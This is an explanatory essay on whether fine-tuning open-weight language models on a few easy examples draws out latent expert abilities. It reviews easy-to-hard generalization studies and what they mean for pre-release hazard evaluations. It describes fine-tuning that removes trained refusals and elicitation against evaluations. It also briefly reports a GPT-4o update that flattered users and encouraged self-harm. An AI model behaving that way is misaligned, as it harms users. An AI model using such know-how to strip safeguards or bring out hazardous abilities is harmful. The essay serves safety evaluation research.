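# Easy Training Examples and the Hidden Expert Abilities of Open-Weight AI Models

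## Open-weight models and the difficulty of measuring what they can do

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Before releasing such a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with biology or cyberattacks.

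It is unclear how far to trust a reassuring test result. One reason for doubt is that, in experiments on harmless subjects, a model trained on a few easy questions in a field answered hard questions in that field almost as well as a model trained on hard ones. If the same holds in hazardous fields, a person with little money or expertise may be able to get more out of a published model than its developer did in testing.

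### How a model comes to have abilities it does not show

Developers train a network to predict text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when the predictions are wrong. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers filter the training data, but there is far too much of it for anyone to decide item by item what the model should learn.

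Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. It needs much less computing power than pretraining. Developers fine-tune base models before release to make them answer questions and decline harmful requests, and other people can fine-tune the released models further.

Neither stage guarantees that a model will show what it has learned. A base model is trained to continue text, and it treats a question as more text to continue. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They left its score on plain translation requests out of their comparison because the model sometimes began with an acceptable translation and then kept writing. It is hard to tell from such an answer whether the model can't translate or just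 didn't stop when the translation was finished.

A model's zero-shot baseline is the score it gets when someone asks it directly, with no examples and no extra training. A latent ability is one the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting, and elicitation means getting the model to show it.

Some elicitation methods require no training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning is another method. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the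 performance gap under study. According to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), people have brought out latent abilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after the model's release.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching a new one

When a model scores better after fine-tuning, the training may have drawn out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Either can happen with a harmless skill such as translation.

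Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small base version of Llama 2 on 32 pairs of sentences, spread over ten directions of translation between English and five other languages. On average, it matched or beat three general-purpose chat models of similar size across those ten directions and an eleventh, English to Croatian. Using 1,024 pairs instead of 32 added about 2 points on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality that here runs from 0 to 100, and using the full set of nearly 75,000 added only another half point. The choice of examples still mattered. After training on German to English alone, the model translated all the other tested languages into English almost as well as a model trained on every direction, but it did much worse out of English, apparently because it had learned the task as writing English.

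Three or four sentence pairs per direction are too few to teach a model a language, so its ability to translate must have come from pretraining. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes a prevailing hypothesis that this ability comes from bilingual passages that appear by chance in the pretraining text.

The gains were only modest for Icelandic and Hausa, neither of which had an identified share above 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining data. After fine-tuning on 1,024 sentence pairs for each language, the model produced words in the right language, but its translations often strayed far from the original meaning. Fine-tuning had to teach the model these languages, and about a thousand examples were too few to do that well.

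For a tester the trouble is that the two cases can look the same beforehand. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can give identical zero-shot scores, and that in both cases scores can rise with more training data. They propose to separate the cases by asking how much information the model takes from its training examples. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is a sum over the n examples in the training set:

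EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

The first term is the model's loss on example i before it trains on that example, which measures how badly the current weights θᵢ₋₁ predict the right answer yᵢ to the question xᵢ. The second is the finished model's average loss, with weights θ*, on new questions of the same kind. The sum of the differences over all the training examples is the amount of generally useful information the model absorbed, in bits. Training on random answers gives an EDL near zero, because they contain nothing that would help with a new question.

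*Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and finds that when an ability is already present, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues see a safety concern in this, because people with limited resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, while an ability that training has to supply presents a higher and more predictable barrier. A practical limit of the measure is that it requires the finished model, so it can't be computed until someone has done the fine-tuning.

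### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Users reach a closed model through its developer, which can filter their requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts and replace the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. When the paper appeared, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face.

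Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with them or withdraw them. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. Whoever runs the model can switch off any filters that sit outside it. The developer also cannot stop anyone from training the model further. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and it can improve the model's performance in a field the user chooses.

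People value open weights for this same freedom. Researchers can study the inside of a capable model without paying to build one, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of minority languages can adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lead at only several months.

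Chan, Bucknall and colleagues raised an early form of the worry about fine-tuning in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that as fine-tuning gets cheaper, more people who mean harm will find an attempt worth the cost, even after accounting for how cheap fine-tuning helps defenders. They were concerned with the next generation of models, since those of 2023 did not seem useful for their example attack, and they stressed how much remained uncertain. Most of the savings they described were in computing, but they also thought that machine-generated examples might one day make specialised training data much cheaper, and easy examples are relevant to that cost.

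### Testing a model as released and at its worst

A hazard evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and for skills such as psychological manipulation. It also acknowledges that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful ability. Passing a hard test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it in a form the testers did not find a way to bring out.

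An as-released evaluation tests the model as the developer publishes it, including its refusals. A worst-case evaluation tests the model after evaluators have modified it as an adversary might, typically by fine-tuning. The case for worst-case evaluation predates the current wave of open releases. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss harmful dormant abilities, and that permission to fine-tune gives auditors a way to look for them.

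The argument is simpler for open-weight models, because users will have that permission anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It proposes that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. It describes ordinary input-output tests as a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour and simulated tampering as a tighter upper bound. Calling simulated tampering an upper bound is generous, because evaluators who modify a model and find nothing have shown only that their own attempt failed, and a better one might succeed.

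Neither kind of test establishes a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model may do alarmingly well on a test and still add little risk if an equally able one has been free to download for a year.

The kind of adversary evaluators have in mind also matters. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can afford. A low-resource adversary is a malicious actor who has little money, computing power or expert knowledge. Tse and colleagues sort possible users into four tiers by skill and resources. They observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a low-resource adversary could not modify these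 models directly. They add that a more capable group can modify a model and publish the result for others to download.

A test against the strongest adversary also covers weaker ones as a measure of what a model can do, but it doesn't show how many people could draw out that ability. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability only after fine-tuning on expert-written material, and concludes that few people could reach it because few could get such material. If easier material would have worked nearly as well, that conclusion may be badly wrong even if the measurement is right.

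### The argument in four premises

The worry about easy training examples can now take the form of an argument.

1. Fine-tuning on easy examples draws out performance on hard problems of the same kind.
2. The model already holds the expert knowledge that the hard problems call for.
3. Easy examples are far cheaper to obtain than expert ones.
4. Tests before release do not allow for this.

If all four premises are true of a model in a particular hazardous field, its pre-release tests understate what a low-resource adversary can obtain from it. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

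In controlled training experiments, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on easy questions and another on hard ones, then give both the same hard test and compare their scores with the zero-shot baseline. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), easy data often produced 70 to 100% of the improvement that hard data did. Results like this one come from harmless subjects, so it is uncertain how well they carry over to hazardous ones.

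The second premise concerns what a particular model has learned, and it can fail for that model even if the first premise holds for others. As the case of Icelandic shows, examples cannot draw out an ability that the model did not acquire in pretraining. The most direct evidence comes from models whose developers used data filtering, the removal of hazardous material from pretraining data. Models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a skill are also useful, because the researchers know the ability is there and can see which methods find it.

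The evidence on the third premise concerns who can write or find examples of each kind, what the examples cost, and how many errors they contain. Casper and colleagues (2026) leave open whether getting training data is a meaningful obstacle at all. They note that even an attack running to thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If expert data are also easy to get, easy examples save an adversary very little, and the remaining worry is the more general one that anybody can fine-tune an open-weight model.

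The fourth can be checked in the technical reports that developers publish with their models. The same 2026 paper found that most reports on frontier open-weight models described no tests under tampering. It identified only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. When a developer does report a worst-case test, its relevance depends on what the evaluators trained the model on. If they used good expert material and the model still did poorly, easy examples would probably have done no better, and the premise fails for that model. If they trained it only to stop refusing, they have not tested what abilities training on a few easy questions in the field would have brought out.

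## The 2024 experiment with easy training questions and hard test questions

The claim that easy examples work almost as well as hard ones comes mainly from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, by Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Peter Clark and Sarah Wiegreffe. They were studying scalable oversight, not misuse. Scalable oversight is the problem of training a model on tasks whose results people struggle to judge. Expert answers are expensive, and on difficult enough questions the experts are often wrong. The paper cites evidence that people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could do well on hard questions after training only on easier ones that people can answer reliably.

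To find out, the researchers needed hard questions with known answers so they could mark the test. They sorted published questions into easy and hard, then compared the effect of training on a few easy ones with that of training on the same number of hard ones.

### The questions and the training

The questions came from four public sets.

| Set | Contents | Easy | Hard | Score without any skill |
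|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from US schools | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 25% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 1,746 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science | High school | College | 25% |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining facts | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 54% |
| GSM8k | 8,792 school maths word problems with no answer choices | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0% |

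The paper uses seven measures of hardness, and the table shows two of them, school level and number of reasoning steps. The others are an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking a question requires (on a five-point scale from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and a score based on how badly several smaller language models predict the right answer. Not every question set had the information for every measure.

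These measures agree only weakly with one another. On ARC, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any of the human ones. In AXRP's episode *35* (2024), a podcast interview, Hase explains that people who write school exams deliberately mix easier and harder questions within each grade to rank the pupils, which leaves the expert ratings unrelated to grade level. Still, nearly all the measures captured real differences in difficulty, because the models did worse on the questions each one marked as harder.

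A question can be hard because it depends on a rare fact or because it takes a long calculation. Expertise in a hazardous field could involve either, so it would be useful to know which kind of difficulty training on easy questions overcomes. Hase told AXRP that he had hoped to separate these factors, but that the available datasets differed in too many ways at once.

Most of the main results come from the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. The researchers also tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the 70-billion-parameter chat version, and two other open-weight models, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b.

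They tried three kinds of training:

- In-context learning puts example questions and answers in the prompt, ahead of the test question, and leaves the model's weights as they are. They used 10 examples for ARC and MMLU and 8 for the other two sets.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal activity. It too leaves the model unchanged. They trained it on 160 questions.
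- QLoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. It also used 160 questions.

MMLU supplied only 603 college questions, so a larger training set would have left too few hard ones for the test. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different training questions.

The paper calls all three methods "finetuning", but its headline figures come from examples in the prompt. Anyone testing a model before release can also put ten easy questions in a prompt, without changing the weights. So the headline result, taken alone, shows an ability that a fairly ordinary test could have found.

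### The Supervision Gap Recovered

The researchers summarised each comparison in one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the hard test. *Easy* is the score after training on easy questions, *Hard* is the score after training on hard ones, and *Unsupervised* is the zero-shot baseline. An SGR of 100% means training on easy questions helped as much as training on hard ones, and 0% means it did not help.

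A model can have a high SGR even if training on easy questions improves its accuracy only slightly. Suppose a model gets 50% of a hard test right when asked directly, 54% after training on easy questions and 55% after training on hard ones. Its SGR is (54 − 50) / (55 − 50), or 80%, but its accuracy rose by only four points and it still gets nearly half the test wrong. A second model with scores of 10%, 70% and 90% has a lower SGR of 60 / 80, or 75%, although training on easy questions raised its accuracy by 60 points.

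The SGR compares two kinds of training data, so a high SGR doesn't show that either kind helped much or that the model reached expert-level skill. On ARC, Hase and colleagues report hard-test scores of 83.1% with no training, 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard ones. The SGR was 97%, but the easy examples added only 6.6 points to a score that was already high. On GSM8k the SGR was 79%, yet Llama 2 70b solved fewer than 30% of the hard problems, whichever examples it had in its prompt.

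SGR also depends on its ceiling, *Hard*, which is the score after training on the same small number of hard questions. A group with thousands of expert-written examples might do much better, so an SGR near 100% doesn't show how much more such a group could get from the model.

### How well easy questions worked

With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70b had an SGR between about 70% and 100% on every set.

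| Hard test questions | SGR | 95% margin of error | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | 96% | ±10 points | 1,588 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 98% | ±36 points | 1,588 |
| ARC, by kind of thinking | 100% | ±20 points | 1,588 |
| MMLU, college level | 97% | ±59 points | 603 |
| StrategyQA, 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 points | 427 |
| GSM8k, 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 points | 333 |

For MMLU and StrategyQA, the SGR narrowly misses being significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 for both). The margins of error are wide partly because there are few hard questions, and partly because the SGR divides by the gain from hard training. When that gain is only a few points, a small change in any of the three scores changes the ratio a lot. Testing on questions of every difficulty narrows the margins to ±27 points for MMLU and ±32 for StrategyQA, but the test then includes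 easy questions. The evidence is strongest for eighth-grade science and much weaker for the college questions, which are the closest to specialist knowledge.

The comparison of model sizes has the same weakness. On the college questions, the SGR was 109% for the smallest Llama 2, 75% for the middle one and 97% for the largest, but the scores after easy and hard training never differed by more than 0.4 points. For the middle model, this difference of at most 0.4 points was a quarter of the benefit of training on hard examples, so the whole benefit must have been less than 2 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the effect is stable across model sizes. That is fair if it means that easy and hard examples are interchangeable, but neither kind helped the middle model much.

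Results with QLoRA were similar for ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, with the SGR again between 70% and 100%, but they were worse for GSM8k. The researchers note that on a GSM8k test covering all difficulties, models trained on easy problems scored about the same as models trained on hard ones. The easy-trained models did better on easy and medium problems, which made up for their weaker results on hard ones. The hard-test result is the relevant one for concerns about what a model can do at the top of its range. Hase told AXRP that the gap seemed to grow on tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

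Training examples also helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. The researchers tested Llama 2 70b on college science after putting high-school, eighth-grade or third-grade examples in its prompt. High-school examples worked about as well as college ones, but the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

A fall of that size can still be small in percentage points. Across all MMLU questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama 2 70b's score from 48.3% to 56.8%. If hard examples add about as much on the college questions, losing 43% of the gain lowers the score by less than 4 percentage points. This helps explain how *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for general readers, could describe scores after third-grade training as almost as good as those after college training.

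### When hard questions cost more or contain more errors

The comparisons so far used equal numbers of easy and hard training questions, all with correct answers. This favors hard data, which usually takes more work to collect and contains more mistakes. Hase and colleagues therefore ran two further comparisons with linear probes on Llama 2 70b.

In one comparison, the researchers assumed that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard questions cost the same as 40 easy ones. At equal cost, training on easy questions gave better scores on the hard test in three of the five settings. In the other two, which sorted ARC questions by kind of thinking and StrategyQA questions by number of facts, training on hard questions eventually did as well or better as the budget grew.

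In the other comparison, they labeled some of the training questions with wrong answers, always mislabeling hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy questions became the better choice once 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones had wrong answers. These error rates are high but believable. The paper cites estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions and at most 72% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

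The argument about open-weight models depends on easy examples being far cheaper than expert ones. These comparisons cannot establish that, because they start by assuming a price difference. The researchers justified the 2:1 ratio by noting that MMLU contains 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but those counts show how many questions were collected, not what they cost. The comparisons do show that easy questions can be the better purchase without an enormous price difference. If easy and hard questions are about equally useful one for one, a modest saving or a modest difference in error rates can be enough.

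The error comparison is probably the more relevant of the two to a low-resource adversary. A person without training in a field can't reliably write or check expert answers, so their error rate on hard material might be well above 20%. But someone who copies questions and answers from a reliable source avoids that problem, so easy material loses most of its advantage.

Hase gave medicine and law as fields in which cheaper training data would be useful. Cheaper data could also help people who mean harm. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in LLMs with Peter Hase*, an April 2024 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, Hase discussed how easy-to-hard generalization could increase the risk of releasing open models.

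### Why ten easy questions might be enough

A model can't learn college chemistry from ten school questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the example questions are. Other researchers have found signs that language models represent internally whether a statement is true. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may push a model to answer according to that representation, which should work for college questions as well as school ones.

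Hase explained the result more fully in an interview with AXRP. In his account, a model picks up both facts and general skills during pretraining, from textbooks and worked problems at every level. It then learns from easy examples that the task is to answer biology questions correctly. Earlier research often found that neural networks failed on problems requiring new combinations of familiar steps. Hase thinks large language models do better because pretraining has already given them many of the facts and skills they need.

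If this explanation is right, the result depends on the model already having the knowledge. The researchers said explicitly that they were not trying to teach a model anything new, and the SGR reflects this. When a model lacks the knowledge, training on a few hard questions does not help it either, so there is no gap for easy questions to recover. The experiment therefore shows only what happens in fields the model has already learned.

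Later evidence fits the idea that training can draw out knowledge without supplying it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no outside answers. It searches for true-or-false labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from each other, then trains the model on them. On GSM8k and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the real answers, even though the model's zero-shot scores were often no better than guessing. The method did somewhat worse than training on real answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and equally well with a 70-billion-parameter one, as one would expect if the larger model had more knowledge to draw out.

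Another possible explanation is that the examples only show the model what an answer should look like. A base model may have learned the answer to a multiple-choice question but still score badly because it hasn't learned to choose one of the options. Any examples in the right format would fix that, regardless of their difficulty.

To test whether format alone explained the result, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with the right format and almost no content. The MMLU version asked which of four foods is usually yellow and what people use to wash dishes. They tried these prompts on Llama 2 70b and Mixtral, alongside the ordinary easy and hard ones. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt was better than the others by a statistically significant margin, so format was not the only thing that mattered. Hase estimated that the trivial questions accounted for "somewhere around half" of the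 effect, though he called this estimate noisy.

The researchers also point out that school questions from ARC improved scores on college questions from MMLU, a different collection. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both sets are four-option multiple choice and the experiment used the same prompt layout for both. A model that had learned only the format from ARC would also have scored higher on MMLU, so the trivial questions are a better control for learning the format.

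By Hase's estimate, about half of the gain seems to need questions from the field, so easy-to-hard generalization involves more than learning the answer format. The other half came from questions that a small child could answer, so a safety tester who skips even that step is using a baseline that anyone could beat. On the full GSM8k set, Llama 2 70b went from 4.8% to 56.2% when it had eight worked examples in its prompt. Much of that gain probably came from showing the base model how to set out a solution.

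### How far the result carries

The test questions were public, and the models had trained on huge amounts of web text, so some models may have seen the answers. The researchers suspected that Qwen-72b had trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. If a few examples of any difficulty are enough to make a model recall memorised answers, contamination raises the *Easy* and *Hard* scores together and pushes the SGR towards 100%. Recalling dangerous published information would still be a hazard, but a model that has memorised an answer may be unable to solve a new problem of the same kind, and a person trying to cause harm is likely to run into new problems.

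The "hard" questions are also only modestly difficult. On ARC they cover eighth-grade science, and on GSM8k they are school arithmetic problems with many steps. Only the college questions come close to requiring specialist knowledge, and none of the sets tests research skill or practical work. Hase and colleagues reply that they could not have answered all the questions themselves, and that harder sets have more errors in their answer keys, which makes results less reliable. Both points are reasonable, but a college multiple-choice exam is still far from testing the kind of expertise that matters in hazard evaluations.

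The sets are also unusually tidy because every question has a definite answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that tidy data can make such methods look better than they are. In one test, they trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The probe did worse when they added a distraction, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the solutions. None of the methods they tried, with or without easy training data, was reliable on all their harder datasets. These findings suggest that the 2024 result would be weaker on messier tasks, but they don't refute it, because the probe is a cruder tool than fine-tuning and comparing numbers is very different from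 solving maths problems.

The models are also old. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and today's open-weight models know far more and have had much more training in answering questions and reasoning at length before release. Easy examples would have more knowledge to draw out of these newer models, but the extra training would leave less for the examples to improve. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

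### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, with the same measure, on models from 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies have varied the difficulty of training examples for other reasons, and their results conflict.

Two papers found that the difficulty of the training problems made little difference. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 50 worked solutions to maths problems that another model had found either easy, medium or hard. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, and the presence of explicit reasoning seemed to matter more than difficulty. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a smaller model learned from a stronger model's feedback on its answers to either school word problems or very advanced maths problems. The final average scores were within two points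 of each other, though both generally trailed those from training on a varied mix.

The conflict is sharpest in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a problem. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares training on the easiest and the hardest tenth of GSM8k. The hard problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points in three models, and the easy ones by only 3 to 15. The easy gain divided by the hard gain, a rough equivalent of the SGR, was 10% for Qwen3-4B, 21% for Qwen3-14B and 40% for Phi-4. But in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found that small Qwen2.5 models trained only on the three easiest levels of a maths set did as well as models trained on all five. On the hardest level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% after training on the three easiest levels and 12.5% after training on all five.

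Both studies used a training method called GRPO, and the way it works may explain why their results differ. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns little. Yadav and colleagues think their small models rarely solved the hard problems and so got no useful signal from them. The stronger models in the other study may have learned little from the easy problems because they could already solve them. Under this kind of training, "easy" therefore has to mean easy for the particular model. Yadav and colleagues expect their result to reverse in models above 70 billion parameters.

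Supervised training on correct answers, which is closer to the 2024 experiment, gives mixed results as well:

- In *LPDS* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B improved after training on variations of maths problems at any level of difficulty, but more consistently after the harder ones.
- In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods helped Qwen models with harder planning-style tasks after practice on easier ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the exception.
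- In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model used the right technical terms 89.9% of the time after training on hard examples only, and 78.7% after the same number of easy ones.

The translation result is a useful counterexample because getting specialist vocabulary right is closer to expert knowledge than school arithmetic is. But it has no zero-shot score for comparison, so the share of the total gain that came from the easy examples cannot be determined.

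The effect may be stronger in newer models. *VisGym* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL and its successor Qwen3-VL, which handle images as well as text, after identical training on easy visual puzzles. The newer model did better on harder versions it had not seen, but this is only a hint because it comes from a single pair of models on tasks such as mazes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the closest retest of the original claim. It used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and found much weaker generalization when questions were ranked by how hard they are for language models.

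## Later experiments on how far the effect reaches

Hase and colleagues mostly used human judgments of difficulty, based on school grades, expert ratings and counts of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues instead sorted questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They then trained models on one level of difficulty at a time and tested them on the other levels. Training on easy questions helped much less with hard ones than the 2024 experiment suggested.

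### Ranking questions by how models answer them

The rankings come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that tested thousands of models on the same benchmarks and published the result for every question. Kordi and colleagues collected the results for six benchmarks and divided each benchmark's questions into ten equal levels of difficulty.

| Benchmark | Contents | Questions | Questions per level (about) | Models in the ranking |
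|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 117 | 5,611 |
| GSM8k | School maths word problems | 1,319 | 132 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition maths, hardest of five grades only | 1,324 | 132 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 1,203 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks that language models find difficult | 5,250 | 525 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 76 | 4,433 |

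To estimate difficulty, they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that dates from 1960. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a language model's ability and β is a question's difficulty, and the model's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. A model with ability 1 has about a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73, and about a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3, because 1 / (1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12.

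Nobody knows the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together by looking for the values that best explain which models got which questions right. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as a simple count of how many models got each one right. The ten levels depend only on that order, so the count would give the same levels.

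Kordi and colleagues tried several more elaborate versions of the formula, which allow for lucky guesses and other factors, and found that they could misplace questions badly. One version put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale. Refitting the simple version with a random quarter of the models barely changed the order of the questions, and Qwen3 models that were not used to make the ranking also scored lower as the levels rose.

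### Training on one level at a time

The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, four from the Qwen2.5 family and three from the Llama 3 family. In each run, they trained a model on questions from a single level, tested it on the other nine levels, and compared each score with the same model's zero-shot baseline on that level.

The gains were concentrated on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on neighbouring easy levels, but the benefit faded quickly and was gone in the harder half. Accuracy kept falling as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened, in some cases to below the zero-shot baseline. Training on the hardest BBH questions likewise made the model worse at the easy ones.

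On ARC, training on any difficulty level changed the scores very little. On GSM8k, Qwen models trained on one level improved moderately on the others, while Llama models mostly did not. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains were just as confined to levels near the one they were trained on.

A drop below the zero-shot baseline means training made the model worse at something it could already do. This can happen for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the worked solutions that come with MATH, every model's score fell significantly. They avoided this by replacing those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. The problems were the same and the solutions were still correct, so the writing style must have caused much of the drop. Something similar could explain some of the drops on other benchmarks. This kind of failure offers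 little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone who makes their copy worse can go back to the original.

The tests also cut off every answer after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. That is short for a competition maths solution, so some of the differences in MATH scores may come from how briefly a model writes.

Two gaps in the results matter for the worry about open-weight models. The researchers never tested a model on the level it had trained on, because the training and test questions would have been the same. They therefore have no score for both training and testing on the hardest questions, which is needed to calculate the Supervision Gap Recovered. The experiment was also inconclusive on GPQA-Extended, a set of graduate-level science questions that came closest to testing expert knowledge, because each level had fewer than 55 questions and the models showed no real sign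 of learning the task.

### What people find hard and what models find hard

Kordi and colleagues also compared their ranking with human measures of difficulty. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8k, but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models, with a correlation of −0.28. (The paper's text gives an even higher figure, 0.56 for answer length on MATH, but a figure caption describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.)

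A question's difficulty for people can be very different from its difficulty for models. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a specialised way of depositing thin films is in the easiest tenth of its set for models. Few people know the technique, but a model's training data may well mention it many times, and the wrong options may be easy to rule out.

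There is some evidence on the other side. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) also ranked questions by leaderboard results, then asked people which question in a pair was harder. The model ranking agreed with the majority of people on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common sense. Guessing would give 50%. However, according to Kordi and colleagues, the earlier team had selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgments, which accounts for part of the agreement. Many participants also said that they found ARC and Winogrande pairs difficult to rank, which would limit how closely any model ranking could match their answers.

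I would expect the two kinds of difficulty to agree more over a wider range.

ARC covers only school science, and all the MATH problems came from the hardest of that benchmark's five grades. Correlations tend to be weaker over such narrow ranges. Height, for example, is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. The weak correlations show that a school grade is a poor guide to model difficulty within a benchmark, but not that the two are unrelated across a whole field, from introductory questions to research problems.

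### Other comparisons of easy and hard training data

Ding and colleagues also ran training experiments, and they too found that models did best when training and test difficulty matched. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths problems from one of seven difficulty levels and compared it with a copy trained on a random mix. This comparison is demanding, because a model trained on one level can do worse than the copy trained on the mix and still be much better than it was before training.

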